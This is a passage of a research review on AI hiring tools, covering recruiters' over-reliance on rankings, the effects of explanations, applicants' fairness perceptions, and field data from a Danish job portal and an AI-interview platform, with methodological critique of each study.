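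The warned participants did not choose better applicants. They had little room to improve, since people with only the basic description already got more than four out of five picks right. The groups also had only about 30 people each. With groups that small, researchers can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or larger, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

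People who opened more of the applicants' pages tended to pick better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. Careful people may both check more and choose better, so these correlations don't establish that checking improves decisions, though Kupfer and colleagues take them as a sign that it does. The warning is a better test because the researchers assigned it at random. It increased checking but did not detectably increase correct picks.

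The warned group rated its own decisions 0.62 standard deviations higher. Two of the four questions behind this rating asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked, so the rating is partly another measure of checking. Still, a warning could do some harm if it leaves people more satisfied with decisions that are no better.

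That the responsibility notice failed is more surprising, because participants who read it reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that everyone in an experiment expects some evaluation, which would shrink the difference between groups. They also cite research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the result. A recruiter who could lose a discrimination case might react more strongly to the notice than a student.

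### Scores, rankings and where people look

The same experiment varied the overview page. Half the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and the others saw separate five-point ratings for education, abilities and personality. People with the single percentage spent less time on that page, 106 seconds against 181 for the first job (a difference of 0.57 standard deviations) and 63 against 106 for the second (0.44). This is weak evidence of less checking, because a page with three ratings per person takes longer to read. The two groups did not differ in their use of the other pages or in how many correct applicants they picked. The paper's summary recommends showing less condensed data to reduce automation bias and improve decisions, which goes beyond these results.

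Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, examined the order in which people clicked through a dashboard. They seem to have reanalysed the Graz experiment, since the number of participants, their ages and their fields of study match, as do the jobs and the planted errors. The 93 participants made 186 selections. In 31 of these, the participant never left the overview page, and all 31 contained at least one error.

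For the rest, Malin and colleagues worked out which applicant each participant had viewed most. Thirty-six participants viewed the top-ranked applicant most for the first job, and 20 did for the second. If attention had been evenly spread, about eight participants would have viewed each applicant most. The three lowest-ranked applicants got little attention. The researchers call this pattern status quo bias, a tendency to stick with the existing option, and treat it as a sign of over-reliance.

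However, every participant saw a ranked list, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's ranking from the effect of being at the top of the page. Participants may also have used the first profile to learn how the dashboard worked, which would help explain why the figure fell by almost half for the second job. And a recruiter who reads the most promising applications first may be using a ranking sensibly.

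Malin and colleagues recommend showing applicants unranked or in random order, but their study had no such group, so they did not test whether removing the ranking leads to better picks. The TaskRabbit experiment by Sühr and colleagues did include a random order, which increased the share of women among participants' first choices, so a ranking can affect who gets picked.

The click records also show that participants who divided their attention more evenly chose better applicants. This link is also only a correlation, and the statistical model explained just 11% of the variation in the quality of participants' selections.

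### Feeling informed and being informed

Vendors and regulators often propose explanations as the remedy for over-reliance. The idea is that recruiters who can see why the software ranked someone highly will notice when the reason is bad. This can work only if recruiters understand the explanation.

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested this with 410 HR managers in Germany. They recreated part of a real recruiting product's dashboard, as shown in the vendor's advertising, with three ranked applicants and a bar for how well each person's skills matched the job. All the managers first assessed this version. They then assessed a second version with one of three kinds of explanation, assigned at random:

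- "Important features" listed what had influenced each applicant's position, such as expected salary and work experience.
- "What if?" described what would change the ranking. For example, the third applicant would come first with five more years of experience.
- "Ranking criteria" gave the software's general rules, such as more than five years of experience and an expected salary below €50,000.

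The managers rated each version for trustworthiness, transparency, clarity, usefulness and whether they could act on it. All three explanations raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and each increase was unlikely to be due to chance.

To measure actual understanding, Kalff and Simbeck asked the managers to answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements about the dashboard, such as "The data foundation is known." The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation was added, grouped by how much the managers said they knew about AI.

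| Explanation | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

*Statistically significant change.

Random guessing would produce 1.67 correct answers on average, so the managers did not understand even the plain version very well. Adding the ranking criteria made every group's answers worse, although managers on the whole rated the dashboard more highly when it included the criteria.

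The only large improvement was among managers who said they knew a lot about AI and were shown the important features. That group's score beforehand was unusually low, probably by chance, which exaggerates the gain. But its final score of 3.35 was well above the other high-knowledge groups' scores on the plain dashboard, so some of the improvement is probably real.

The managers who rated their own knowledge highest did worst on the plain dashboard, and Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence. They also say that explanations improve perceptions only among people with at least moderate knowledge. This is less certain, because the low-knowledge managers' ratings rose by a similar 0.2 to 0.3 points, and with only about 30 of these managers for each kind of explanation, a real change was hard to detect.

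Everyone saw the plain version first, and no group saw it twice. Fatigue could therefore explain some of the fall in correct answers, and ratings may have risen partly because managers recognised that the second version was meant to be better. Neither would account for why the three explanations had such different effects on understanding. The managers did not choose any applicants, so the experiment can't show whether misunderstanding an explanation leads to worse hiring.

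### Same advice, different reasons

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022, revised 2024) measured people's decisions and found that an explanation can change which AI advice people reject without making them better at spotting mistakes. They recruited 600 lay people through Prolific. Each participant read 14 short biographies from the web and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher, with a bonus for accuracy. Recruiting software makes similar predictions when it searches online profiles for job candidates.

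All participants saw the same AI recommendations. A third of them saw no explanation. For the others, the screen highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, using colour to show which occupation each word pointed to. The highlights came from two real models. The researchers restricted one model to words related to the two jobs, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd", and the other to words that predict a person's gender. The gender words included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer so that they could change the explanation without changing the advice.

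| Person in the biography | AI's answer | Number | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | teacher | 3 | yes |
| Woman, professor | teacher | 3 | no |
| Woman, professor | professor | 1 | yes |
| Man, professor | professor | 3 | yes |
| Man, teacher | professor | 3 | no |
| Man, teacher | teacher | 1 | yes |

The AI was right on eight of the 14, and all six errors matched the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women. Earlier research had found that real models tend to make such errors even without seeing pronouns.

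The researchers measured fairness by comparing error rates for women and men:

Gap for professors = | share of women professors called teachers − share of men professors called teachers |

Gap for teachers = | share of women teachers called professors − share of men teachers called professors |

Someone who always followed the AI would misjudge three of the four women professors and none of the three men, a gap of 75 percentage points. The gap for teachers would also be 75 points.

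Neither kind of highlighting made participants more accurate, or better at overriding wrong recommendations while accepting right ones, than those who saw no explanation. But people who saw gendered words highlighted rejected more of the recommendations that matched the stereotype, whether right or wrong, and the gaps in error rates shrank. People who saw job-related words highlighted accepted more stereotypical recommendations, and the gaps grew.

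Decisions can become fairer without becoming more accurate. Suppose a participant overrides one in three of the stereotypical recommendations in each group, at random. She corrects the mistakes about one woman professor and one man teacher, but makes new ones about one woman teacher and one man professor. She still gets eight of the 14 right. However, she now misjudges two of the four women professors and one of the three men professors, so the gap in error rates falls from 75 percentage points to 17.

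A participant could blindly override the stereotypical recommendations without lowering her overall accuracy because exactly half of them were wrong. If a tool were right on 90% of such recommendations, nine out of ten blind overrides would create a mistake. An employer could therefore see smaller gaps between groups but worse decisions overall.

The effect was also small. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article for the University of Texas at Austin, Gallaga reports that people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often with gendered highlights than with job-related ones. Over 14 biographies, that is less than one extra override per person.

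After the task, participants who had seen explanations rated the AI's fairness on three questions, including whether its procedures were free of bias. They gave lower ratings when the highlights were gendered. People who gave lower ratings had overridden more of the AI's advice, but they had been no better at choosing which advice to override. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that perceived fairness influences reliance, but some people may have rated the AI as unfair because they had often disagreed with it during the task. The effect of the highlights on ratings and overrides is more certain, because the researchers assigned the highlights at random.

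People who see that a model uses the word "wife" to assess candidates have a good reason to distrust it, but they still don't know which of its answers are wrong. The job-related highlights are more worrying for hiring, because people who saw them thought the process was fairer and challenged it less, even though the model made exactly the same errors. A vendor could remove every gendered word from a model, show recruiters a list of job-related reasons, and still sell them a tool that overlooks qualified women.

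### Numbers, reasons or background information

Software can also show people what to consider and leave them to work out the answer. *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection* (Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. Its 397 British participants chose a partner for a short task, which is simpler than hiring but also involves weighing a person's qualities.

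Participants divided 100 points among four traits they wanted in a partner: competence, trustworthiness, sociability and attractiveness. They did this for two tasks. In one, the pair would solve abstract puzzles, so competence mattered most. In the other, they would send each other money that increased when sent, so each needed a partner who would send some back. After dividing the points once, participants saw the AI's support and could revise their choices. Depending on their group, they saw recommended points, recommended points with an explanation, or a "knowledge nudge" that described the traits that mattered for the task without giving numbers. The researchers had written the support in advance with ChatGPT.

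| Share who relied on the support | Recommendation | With explanation | Knowledge nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle task | 27% | 33% | 44% |
| Trust task | 29% | 30% | 32% |

The type of support had a significant effect in the puzzle task (a standardised coefficient of 0.19) but not in the trust task. Most people in every group did not rely on the support.

The 44% needs caution, because Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues had to measure reliance on the nudge differently. For the two groups with recommended points, they calculated how similar the final points (f) were to the advice (a):

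Similarity = Σ(a × f) ÷ (√Σa² × √Σf²)

The symbol Σ means adding up over the four traits, and a result of 1 means the two sets of points have the same proportions. The researchers counted a result above 0.978 as at least partial reliance, unless the participant had changed nothing. The nudge contained no numbers, so they checked whether the final points put the traits in roughly the order it suggested. By that rule, someone who already had the suggested order and ignored the nudge would count as relying on it. The gap between 27% and 33% doesn't have this problem, but in groups of about 134 people it could easily be due to chance.

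The similarity measure also has a weakness, because it depends on where people ended up and not on how far they moved. Suppose the AI recommends 50 points for competence, 30 for trustworthiness, 15 for sociability and 5 for attractiveness. A participant starts with 45, 30, 17 and 8, then changes to 40, 30, 20 and 10. She has moved away from the advice, but her final similarity is 0.982, so she counts as partly relying on it.

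The effect on participants' opinions of the AI was clearer. On a seven-point scale, they rated its intelligence at 5.19 with a recommendation alone, 5.61 with an explanation and 5.84 with the nudge. Those who thought it more intelligent were more likely to rely on it. In the trust task, those who thought it more socially skilled were less likely to rely on it, which the researchers had not expected. None of the support types changed participants' sense of freedom to make their own decision. All the advice was sensible, so the experiment could not test whether explanations or nudges help people reject bad advice.

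### Which effects have held up

Of these changes to the screen or instructions, only the error warning and the highlighted words have reasonable evidence of an effect on behaviour. The warning led people to check more, and the highlights changed which recommendations they overrode. The knowledge nudge may have increased reliance in one task. The explanations for HR managers raised ratings but usually left understanding unchanged or made it worse, and nobody measured whether they affected decisions. The responsibility notice changed how responsible people felt, but the researchers detected no other effect.

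Each positive effect comes from a single experiment. If the two Graz papers describe the same participants, neither replicates the other, and the implicit association test in the résumé experiment has not been tested elsewhere either.

The most common finding is that explanations rarely help people reject wrong advice. The personnel-selection research mentioned earlier found this with highlighted words and with simple bar charts, and the result for highlighted words was the same without a time limit. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports that explanations about fairness led to slightly better decisions but did not significantly reduce automation bias.

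Some explanations can still help. In the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, photographs of similar meals helped people catch errors by giving them something to compare with the meal in front of them. A hiring tool could similarly point to the line in a résumé that supposedly proves a required qualification, so that a recruiter could quickly check it. None of these hiring experiments tested that kind of explanation.

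## Surveys and choice experiments on what applicants think is fair

Researchers study applicants' reactions to hiring software by asking people to rate hiring systems, choose between them, or decide whether to apply. Experience applying for jobs helps participants in these studies, though it prepares them poorly for studies in which they play recruiters. Many participants have also encountered such software. In a 2026 study of American job seekers, three-quarters said an AI system had evaluated them before.

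### Rating, choosing and applying

In a vignette study, participants read a short scenario and rate how fair it is. Researchers change one detail, such as whether a manager or an algorithm makes the decision, and compare the ratings. Vignettes are inexpensive and can describe systems that don't exist yet, but participants have nothing at stake. Ratings are also hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants on average considered hiring itself unfair, so a low rating for AI hiring may partly reflect their view of hiring in general.

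Many researchers ask about several kinds of fairness separately. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) describes three from the psychology of justice: whether the outcome is fair (distributive), whether the process is consistent and impartial (procedural), and whether people get respect and an adequate explanation (interactional).

In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between two systems that differ in several features. Researchers randomize each feature so they can estimate how much it affects the choice. The choices are still hypothetical, but they force participants to make trade-offs that a vignette lets them avoid, since almost anyone will say that an appeal would be fair.

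In an entry experiment, participants decide whether to apply for something, with real money depending on the result. This measures their behaviour but not the reason for it. Someone may decide not to apply because the evaluation seems unfair or because they expect to lose.

### Vignettes since 2018

In a 2018 study, Min Kyung Lee gave people vignettes about management decisions. Participants rated algorithms and human managers as equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but rated algorithms as less fair at hiring and evaluating workers. According to Wang, Harper and Zhu's summary in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), this was because people thought algorithms lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgements.

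Later studies did not all agree. Christopher Starke and colleagues' review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), found that political ideology and self-interest influenced fairness ratings, while results for demographic characteristics were inconclusive. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), another review, notes that the 58 studies Starke and colleagues covered defined fairness in different ways, which helps explain the inconclusive results. The definition can greatly affect the findings. In one study of university admissions that Starke and colleagues discuss, students' views of the procedure affected whether they would leave a university that used an algorithm, while their views of the outcomes affected the university's reputation.

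For hiring, most of the evidence since then supports Lee. *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* (2023) reports four online studies in which people in the role of applicant rated hiring by algorithm as less fair than hiring by a person, with or without an algorithm's help. They did so whether or not the outcome was favourable. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*. Algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust, and made employers less attractive. The type of interaction and the extent of the decision affected these reactions. Moritz and colleagues also examined the type of task, which was central to Lee's account, but do not list it among the conditions that mattered.

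### How to read a weight from choices

Vignettes usually hold a system's accuracy fixed, so they cannot show whether people would give up some accuracy for a fairer procedure. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used a conjoint experiment to find out. They recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through Prolific. Each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which of the two they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied in six features:

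- Who decides: the AI alone, a person choosing among applicants who pass an AI screen, or a person who receives the AI's suggestions.
- The error rate: the system wrongly rejects 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.
- Explanation: applicants get a meaningful explanation of the decision, or none.
- Opt-out: applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start, or can't.
- Appeal: a person will review a rejection again, or won't.
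- Audit: there is an independent audit for bias, or there isn't.

Participants saw 30,704 systems in total (1,919 people × 8 pairs × 2 systems), and about half offered an appeal. They chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without one:

Weight of the appeal = 57.9% − 42.3% = 15.6 percentage points

Because the computer assigned features at random, systems that offered an appeal were on average no better in other respects. The difference therefore measures the effect of the appeal.

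The 15.6-point weight understates how strongly participants preferred systems with an appeal, because it averages over all pairs. In about half the pairs, both systems offered an appeal or neither did, so the appeal could not affect the choice and exactly half the systems won. When only one system offered an appeal, participants must have chosen it about 66% of the time, which is roughly 50% plus the weight.

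| Feature | Weight, in percentage points | Approximate share choosing it over a system without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of 10% instead of 30% | 28.5 | 79% |
| A person makes the decision | 27.2 | 77% |
| Appeal | 15.6 | 66% |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | 63% |
| Explanation | 12.8 | 63% |
| Bias audit | 6.8 | 57% |

Participants valued a human decision-maker about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. They slightly preferred a person who received suggestions (28.7 points) to one who saw only the applicants who had passed an AI screen (25.7).

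The weights can also predict a particular choice. In one pair, System A left the decision to the AI, wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. System B had a person decide after AI suggestions, wrongly rejected 30% and gave an explanation. The systems were otherwise the same. System B gains 28.7 points for having a person decide and 12.8 for the explanation, and loses 28.5 for its errors, for a net gain of 13. About 63% of participants should therefore prefer System B, despite its higher error rate.

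A feature can have a positive average weight even if most people don't want it. Suppose one person in three chooses entirely on the basis of the appeal, giving it a weight of 50 points, and the other two slightly prefer systems without one, giving it a weight of −5 each. The average would be about 13 points. The preference for human decision-makers, at least, seems to have been widespread. About 77% of participants chose systems with a human decision-maker more often than systems where the AI decided alone, though eight choices give only a rough idea of any one person's preferences.

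The audit had the smallest weight, although New York City's Local Law 144 requires one for employers who use such tools. The law also requires a notice explaining how to request an alternative process, but employers do not have to offer that process.

### When the software makes few mistakes

Two common explanations for why people value a fair procedure are that it corrects mistakes and that it shows respect, which people may value even when the result stays the same. Psychologists have found, for example, that a chance to speak makes a decision seem fairer to people even when they speak too late to change it.

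The two explanations make different predictions about appeals. A system with a 30% error rate wrongly rejects three times as many qualified applicants as one with a 10% error rate. If people value appeals only for correcting these mistakes, the weight they give to appeals should rise steeply with the error rate.

The weights of the three features hardly changed when the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. At 10%, the appeal had a weight of 15.0 points, the opt-out 12.2 and the audit 6.6. At 30%, the estimated weights were higher by only 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2 points, respectively. A non-significant change can mean that a study was too small to detect one, so the researchers had decided in advance to treat any change of less than five points as negligible. The plausible range for each change fell within that limit.

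Procedure therefore still mattered when errors were relatively few. The experiment can't show whether procedure would matter with a nearly perfect system, because even the best system tested rejected one in ten qualified applicants.

The weight respondents gave to a human decision-maker was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If they valued humans for correcting errors, the weight should have risen with the error rate. However, the decline may not be real, because it was not significant under a different statistical model.

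Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, but they acknowledge other explanations. People may doubt that an appeal would work at a company whose software makes so many mistakes, which could cancel out the greater need for one. Participants may also have treated the table as a checklist and picked the system with more good features. Someone who did this would give an appeal the same weight at every error rate without having any view about respect. Although 92% of participants noticed that the error rate varied, they may not have worked out what it implied for an appeal.

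The features also had no drawbacks in the study. In practice, an appeal takes time and may fail, and an applicant who asks for a human evaluation might worry about seeming difficult, so the weights probably overstate how many people would use these options.

### Giving up money to avoid an AI evaluator

In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) tested whether people would act on such preferences. The 1,191 participants, all UK residents, did timed addition problems and then wrote a short application describing their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done. An evaluator scored each application from 1 to 10 and ranked it against three others.

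Participants who applied got £16 if they ranked first in their group of four and nothing otherwise. Those who did not apply got £4, which is also what an average participant could expect from applying (£16 × ¼). Each participant made this decision for four kinds of evaluation: by a person, by a person who had seen ChatGPT's score, by ChatGPT after it received a person's score, and by ChatGPT alone. The human evaluators' pay depended on how many problems their top-ranked candidate had solved, which gave them a reason to choose well.

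| Share who applied | Person | Person with AI advice | AI with human advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 33.1% | 32.4% | 31.0% | 30.0% |
| Women | 33.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 28.8% |

Applications fell by 3.2 percentage points among men and 4.6 among women when ChatGPT was the only evaluator. Overall, the employer would have lost about one applicant in nine. When a person made the decision with AI advice, neither group's applications fell by a statistically significant amount.

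The reluctance came mainly from people who disliked competition. Earlier in the experiment, participants had chosen between a fixed payment for each correct sum and a tournament that paid only the best of four. Among those who had chosen the fixed payment, the share who applied fell from 20.3% to 15.8% for men and from 23.4% to 19.2% for women. Men who had chosen the tournament applied about as often whoever the evaluator was. Among women who had chosen it, the share fell from 55.4% to 50.0%, but this could be due to chance.

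Irlenbusch and colleagues say that AI deterred women more than men, but the evidence is thin. The overall falls in application rates for women and men differ by only 1.4 points, and among less competitive participants the fall was slightly larger for men. They also say in the paper's summary that less competitive women applied least often, but less competitive men applied even less often.

It is also unclear whether perceived fairness contributed to the fall in applications. Participants expected ChatGPT to score them 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than a person would, which is a good reason not to apply even if they considered it fair. The researchers adjusted for expected scores and still found the same fall. But they seem to have entered all four of a participant's expected scores for every decision, instead of matching each decision with the score expected from that evaluator. Those four scores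 are the same for all of a participant's decisions, so they cannot explain why the decisions differ.

The actual scores suggest that the women's reluctance could lose them an advantage over men. ChatGPT gave women 6.2 on average and men 4.8, while human evaluators gave both about 6.7. These figures need checking because the paper reports only borderline significance for women's advantage under ChatGPT (p-values of about 0.09), which is hard to reconcile with such a large gap between groups of several hundred people.

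The experiment also varied whether evaluators would see participants' gender, and participants knew which condition they were in. Disclosure made no significant difference to applications, but the estimates were imprecise. The plausible effects ranged from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 5 for men, and from a fall of 7 to a rise of 9 for women. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as that of the AI evaluator. The comparison of evaluators was more precise because each person made all four decisions.

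A human decision-maker moved choices by 27 points in the conjoint experiment, but a human evaluator increased applications by only about 4 points in the entry experiment. These results are compatible, because someone who mildly prefers a human can choose the human system every time in a conjoint experiment and give up nothing. In the entry experiment, the same person would give up a chance of £16 only if the preference were strong or the decision were already close. The American job seekers showed a similar gap between opinion and intention. On a five-point scale, they rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 and their intention to apply to employers who used it at 3.24.

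### People who have been judged, and onlookers

Participants in a vignette study often rate decisions about somebody else, while real applicants rate decisions about themselves. Applicants also usually know the result by then, and it affects their view of the system.

Wang, Harper and Zhu measured this effect with 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. The workers read about an algorithm that would decide who received a "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Half saw a table showing similar error rates for all groups. The other half saw a biased version, with error rates of 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, and similar gaps by race and age. The researchers then told each worker that the algorithm had passed or failed them, although they had actually assigned the results at random.

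Failing lowered the fairness rating by about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale, and bias lowered it by 0.4. The table shows the ratings that the researchers' statistical model predicts for workers who had expected to pass, as most had.

| | Told they passed | Told they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar error rates for all groups | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Biased error rates | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The biased algorithm got higher fairness ratings from people it had passed than the unbiased algorithm got from people it had failed. Onlookers have no result of their own to be pleased or upset about, so bias against a group should affect their ratings more. Neither the experiment nor the conjoint study included onlookers.

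Studies of how fair people consider AI hiring have conflicting results, perhaps partly because the participants had different roles. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study by Choung and colleagues in which online workers who assessed the fairness of hiring outcomes considered AI fairer than people, and another in which applicants considered AI screening less fair. The studies probably differed in other ways too.

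The Mechanical Turk experiment also seems to contradict the conjoint study on procedure. Workers gave similar ratings whether staff reviewed the algorithm's decisions or the algorithm decided alone, and whether the organisation published details of the algorithm or kept them secret. This is probably because each worker read about only one system. Without a comparison, people may not notice that staff review is missing. The conjoint experiment showed the two options side by side, which makes small differences easy to see but probably exaggerates their importance. Real applicants usually encounter one employer's system at a time, as the Mechanical Turk workers did.

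Fairness ratings also depend on when applicants are asked. *A meta‐analysis of change in applicants' perceptions of fairness*, which combined 45 results from studies that had asked the same applicants more than once, found that ratings fell during the selection process, and fell more steeply among people who had expected it to be fair. After unjust treatment, ratings fell between the start and end of the test but rose again after the decision. An employer who surveys applicants straight after a test could therefore get different ratings from one who waits until they know the result.

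### When perceived and measured fairness part

Researchers measure fairness by comparing selection rates or error rates between groups, but an applicant sees only one decision. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 equally qualified Black applicants apply, and the software selects 100 white applicants and 80 Black applicants. Of the 920 Black applicants it rejects, 20 would have been selected at the white applicants' rate. None of them can tell from their own rejection whether they are among those 20, so a survey of all 920 could easily miss the disparity.

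In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) report the opposite case, in which perceptions of bias differed although the outcomes did not. Their 215 participants had a short video interview for an imaginary customer support job. The interviewer was a lifelike avatar, run by a language model, that appeared to be a Black or white man or woman. Afterwards, the avatar gave every participant the same scripted rejection.

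Every participant was rejected, but those whose interviewer was of a different race were more likely to feel that their ethnicity had influenced their treatment. Their average score for perceived ethnic bias was 2.19 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.82 for those whose interviewer was of the same race. Both averages are well below the midpoint, so most people did not suspect bias. The interviews varied because the avatars responded to what people said, but all four avatars had the same instructions and voice settings.

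Participants who shared only their race or only their gender with the avatar also rated the outcome less fair (about 2.6) than those who shared both or neither (2.9). This pattern is harder to explain and may be a coincidence, since the researchers tested many comparisons. Lau and colleagues conclude that an avatar's identity affects perceived fairness more than trust. However, they measured trust before the rejection and fairness after it, so the timing may explain the difference.

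The procedure was unfair to all participants in one respect, because nobody had assessed their answers. They had no way of knowing this, and one wrote that the decision was fair, given their lack of experience in that type of job.

Giving people more information would not necessarily make their perceptions of fairness match measured fairness. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed 85 people how accurately an AI system detected cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred a combined system that was equally accurate for both groups when models trained on each group separately were equally accurate. When one group's model was more accurate, they tended to consider it fairer for the combined system to keep that difference. Their judgements depended on what they believed had caused the gap, which a comparison of accuracy rates leaves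 out. Some participants came from computer science mailing lists and the scenario was medical, so job applicants might judge a hiring tool differently.

Lindermayr and colleagues argue that a fair system must meet formal criteria and also seem fair to the people it judges. Employers have a practical reason to care about applicants' perceptions, because Starke and colleagues found that applicants who consider an algorithmic procedure unfair are less inclined to pursue the job. But perceived fairness would be hard to apply as a requirement. An employer that rejects 95% of applicants would probably get worse ratings than one that rejects half, even if both used the same unbiased software. Ratings are also easy to improve without changing who gets hired, for example by matching the avatar to the applicant or, as the experiment with German HR managers suggests, by adding an explanation that people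 like but do not understand.

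## Field trials and records of deployed hiring tools

Researchers who study real hiring can follow applicants to an interview, a job offer or a first month at work, and the recruiters they observe have their usual reasons to choose well. But the researchers give up control, because the employer decides how the process runs, recruiters can ignore the software, and applicants can drop out. Researchers also tend to see only the part of the process that their partner records. For example, a job portal records whom its recruiters contacted but not who got the job, and a software vendor records whom its tool recommended but not whom the employer hired.

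Some of these studies are field experiments, in which researchers or employers randomly assign real applicants to different procedures. Others compare existing records of decisions made with and without a tool. Records can cover far more decisions, but the comparison is harder to interpret because recruiters may have used the tool only for some kinds of job.

### Gender balance at a Danish job portal

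Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers analysed records of a deployed hiring tool in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer, search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has shown them 100 recommended candidates at the start of each search. They can check this list before searching for more people, or skip it and rely on their own searches. Between April 2023 and July 2025, they checked it for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695.

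The researchers measured gender balance with a ratio:

Parity ratio = share of available women's CVs selected ÷ share of available men's CVs selected

A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of being contacted. At 0.8, recruiters would contact 80 women for every 100 men if the database held equal numbers of each.

To see what the software would have done alone, Kaya and Bogers took its highest-ranked candidates for each job, as many as the recruiter had contacted. The ratio for these candidates was 0.699. The table shows the ratios for the candidates recruiters saw in a list, those they clicked on to read more, and those they contacted.

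| | List skipped | List checked | Checked: from the list | Checked: from later searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.734 | 0.650 | 0.754 |
| Clicked | 0.693 | 0.783 | 0.743 | 0.792 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.876 |

Recruiters contacted a more gender-balanced group than the software would have, whether or not they used its list. The ratio also rose at each step from viewing to contacting. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to recruiters taking more care over whom they contact. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so they could not simply have counted women and men, although a CV can give other clues to gender.

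The evidence is weaker for the claim that people and software together produced the fairest lists. The averages for contacted candidates differ by only 0.041 between jobs where recruiters checked the list and jobs where they didn't (the paper's text gives 0.063, which doesn't match its table). Recruiters chose when to skip the check, partly based on the industry and how hard the job looked, so the two sets of jobs may already have differed.

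The software's own rankings suggest that the jobs where recruiters checked its list differed from the jobs where they skipped it. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all jobs, so the ratio must have been about 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. That difference of 0.03 existed before any recruiter made a choice. For the full lists of 100, the same calculation gives a difference of about 0.05, which is larger than the gap it would need to explain. The apparent benefit of combining people and software could therefore come mostly from the mix of jobs.

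Kaya and Bogers think the ratio may have been high in later searches because seeing the recommendations influenced how recruiters searched. But it may also have been high because recruiters had already contacted many of the most suitable men from the list, so fewer were left to find.

Part of the overall imbalance probably reflects which employers were hiring. The ratio compares all women with all men in the database, whatever their occupation, so a month with many vacancies for electricians will lower it even if recruiters treat everyone alike. But when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within 87 job categories, men still had the advantage in 74. The ratio was 0.73 in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, and 1.39 in executive management, where men had 75%.

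Jobindex has data on how candidates replied, but not on who was hired. About 15% of those contacted responded positively, 14% responded negatively, and the rest did not reply. More balanced lists got slightly more positive replies, but the relationship was negligible. This shows that recruiters did not lose candidates' interest by contacting more women, though the replies don't measure whether employers thought the candidates were good.

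### Adding an AI interview to the résumé

Two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1 came closer to measuring the quality of recruiters' choices. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *Better Together*, tested whether recruiters choose better when they have the results of an interview conducted by AI. Two of the four researchers have ties to micro1.

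The interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes. The AI asks about each skill the job requires, follows up on the answers, and sets a short coding task for technical roles. It then writes a report that rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior".

In the information experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs and 1,108 of them completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided those who completed it into two groups. Recruiters for one group saw each person's résumé and an automatic score for how well it matched the job. Recruiters for the other group also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists, without knowing which group they came from, and passed or failed them.

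The pipeline experiment tested the AI interview as an ordinary employer would use it. The researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job to normal screening or to a process that began with an invitation to the AI interview. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group.

| | Information experiment | Pipeline experiment |
|---|---|---|
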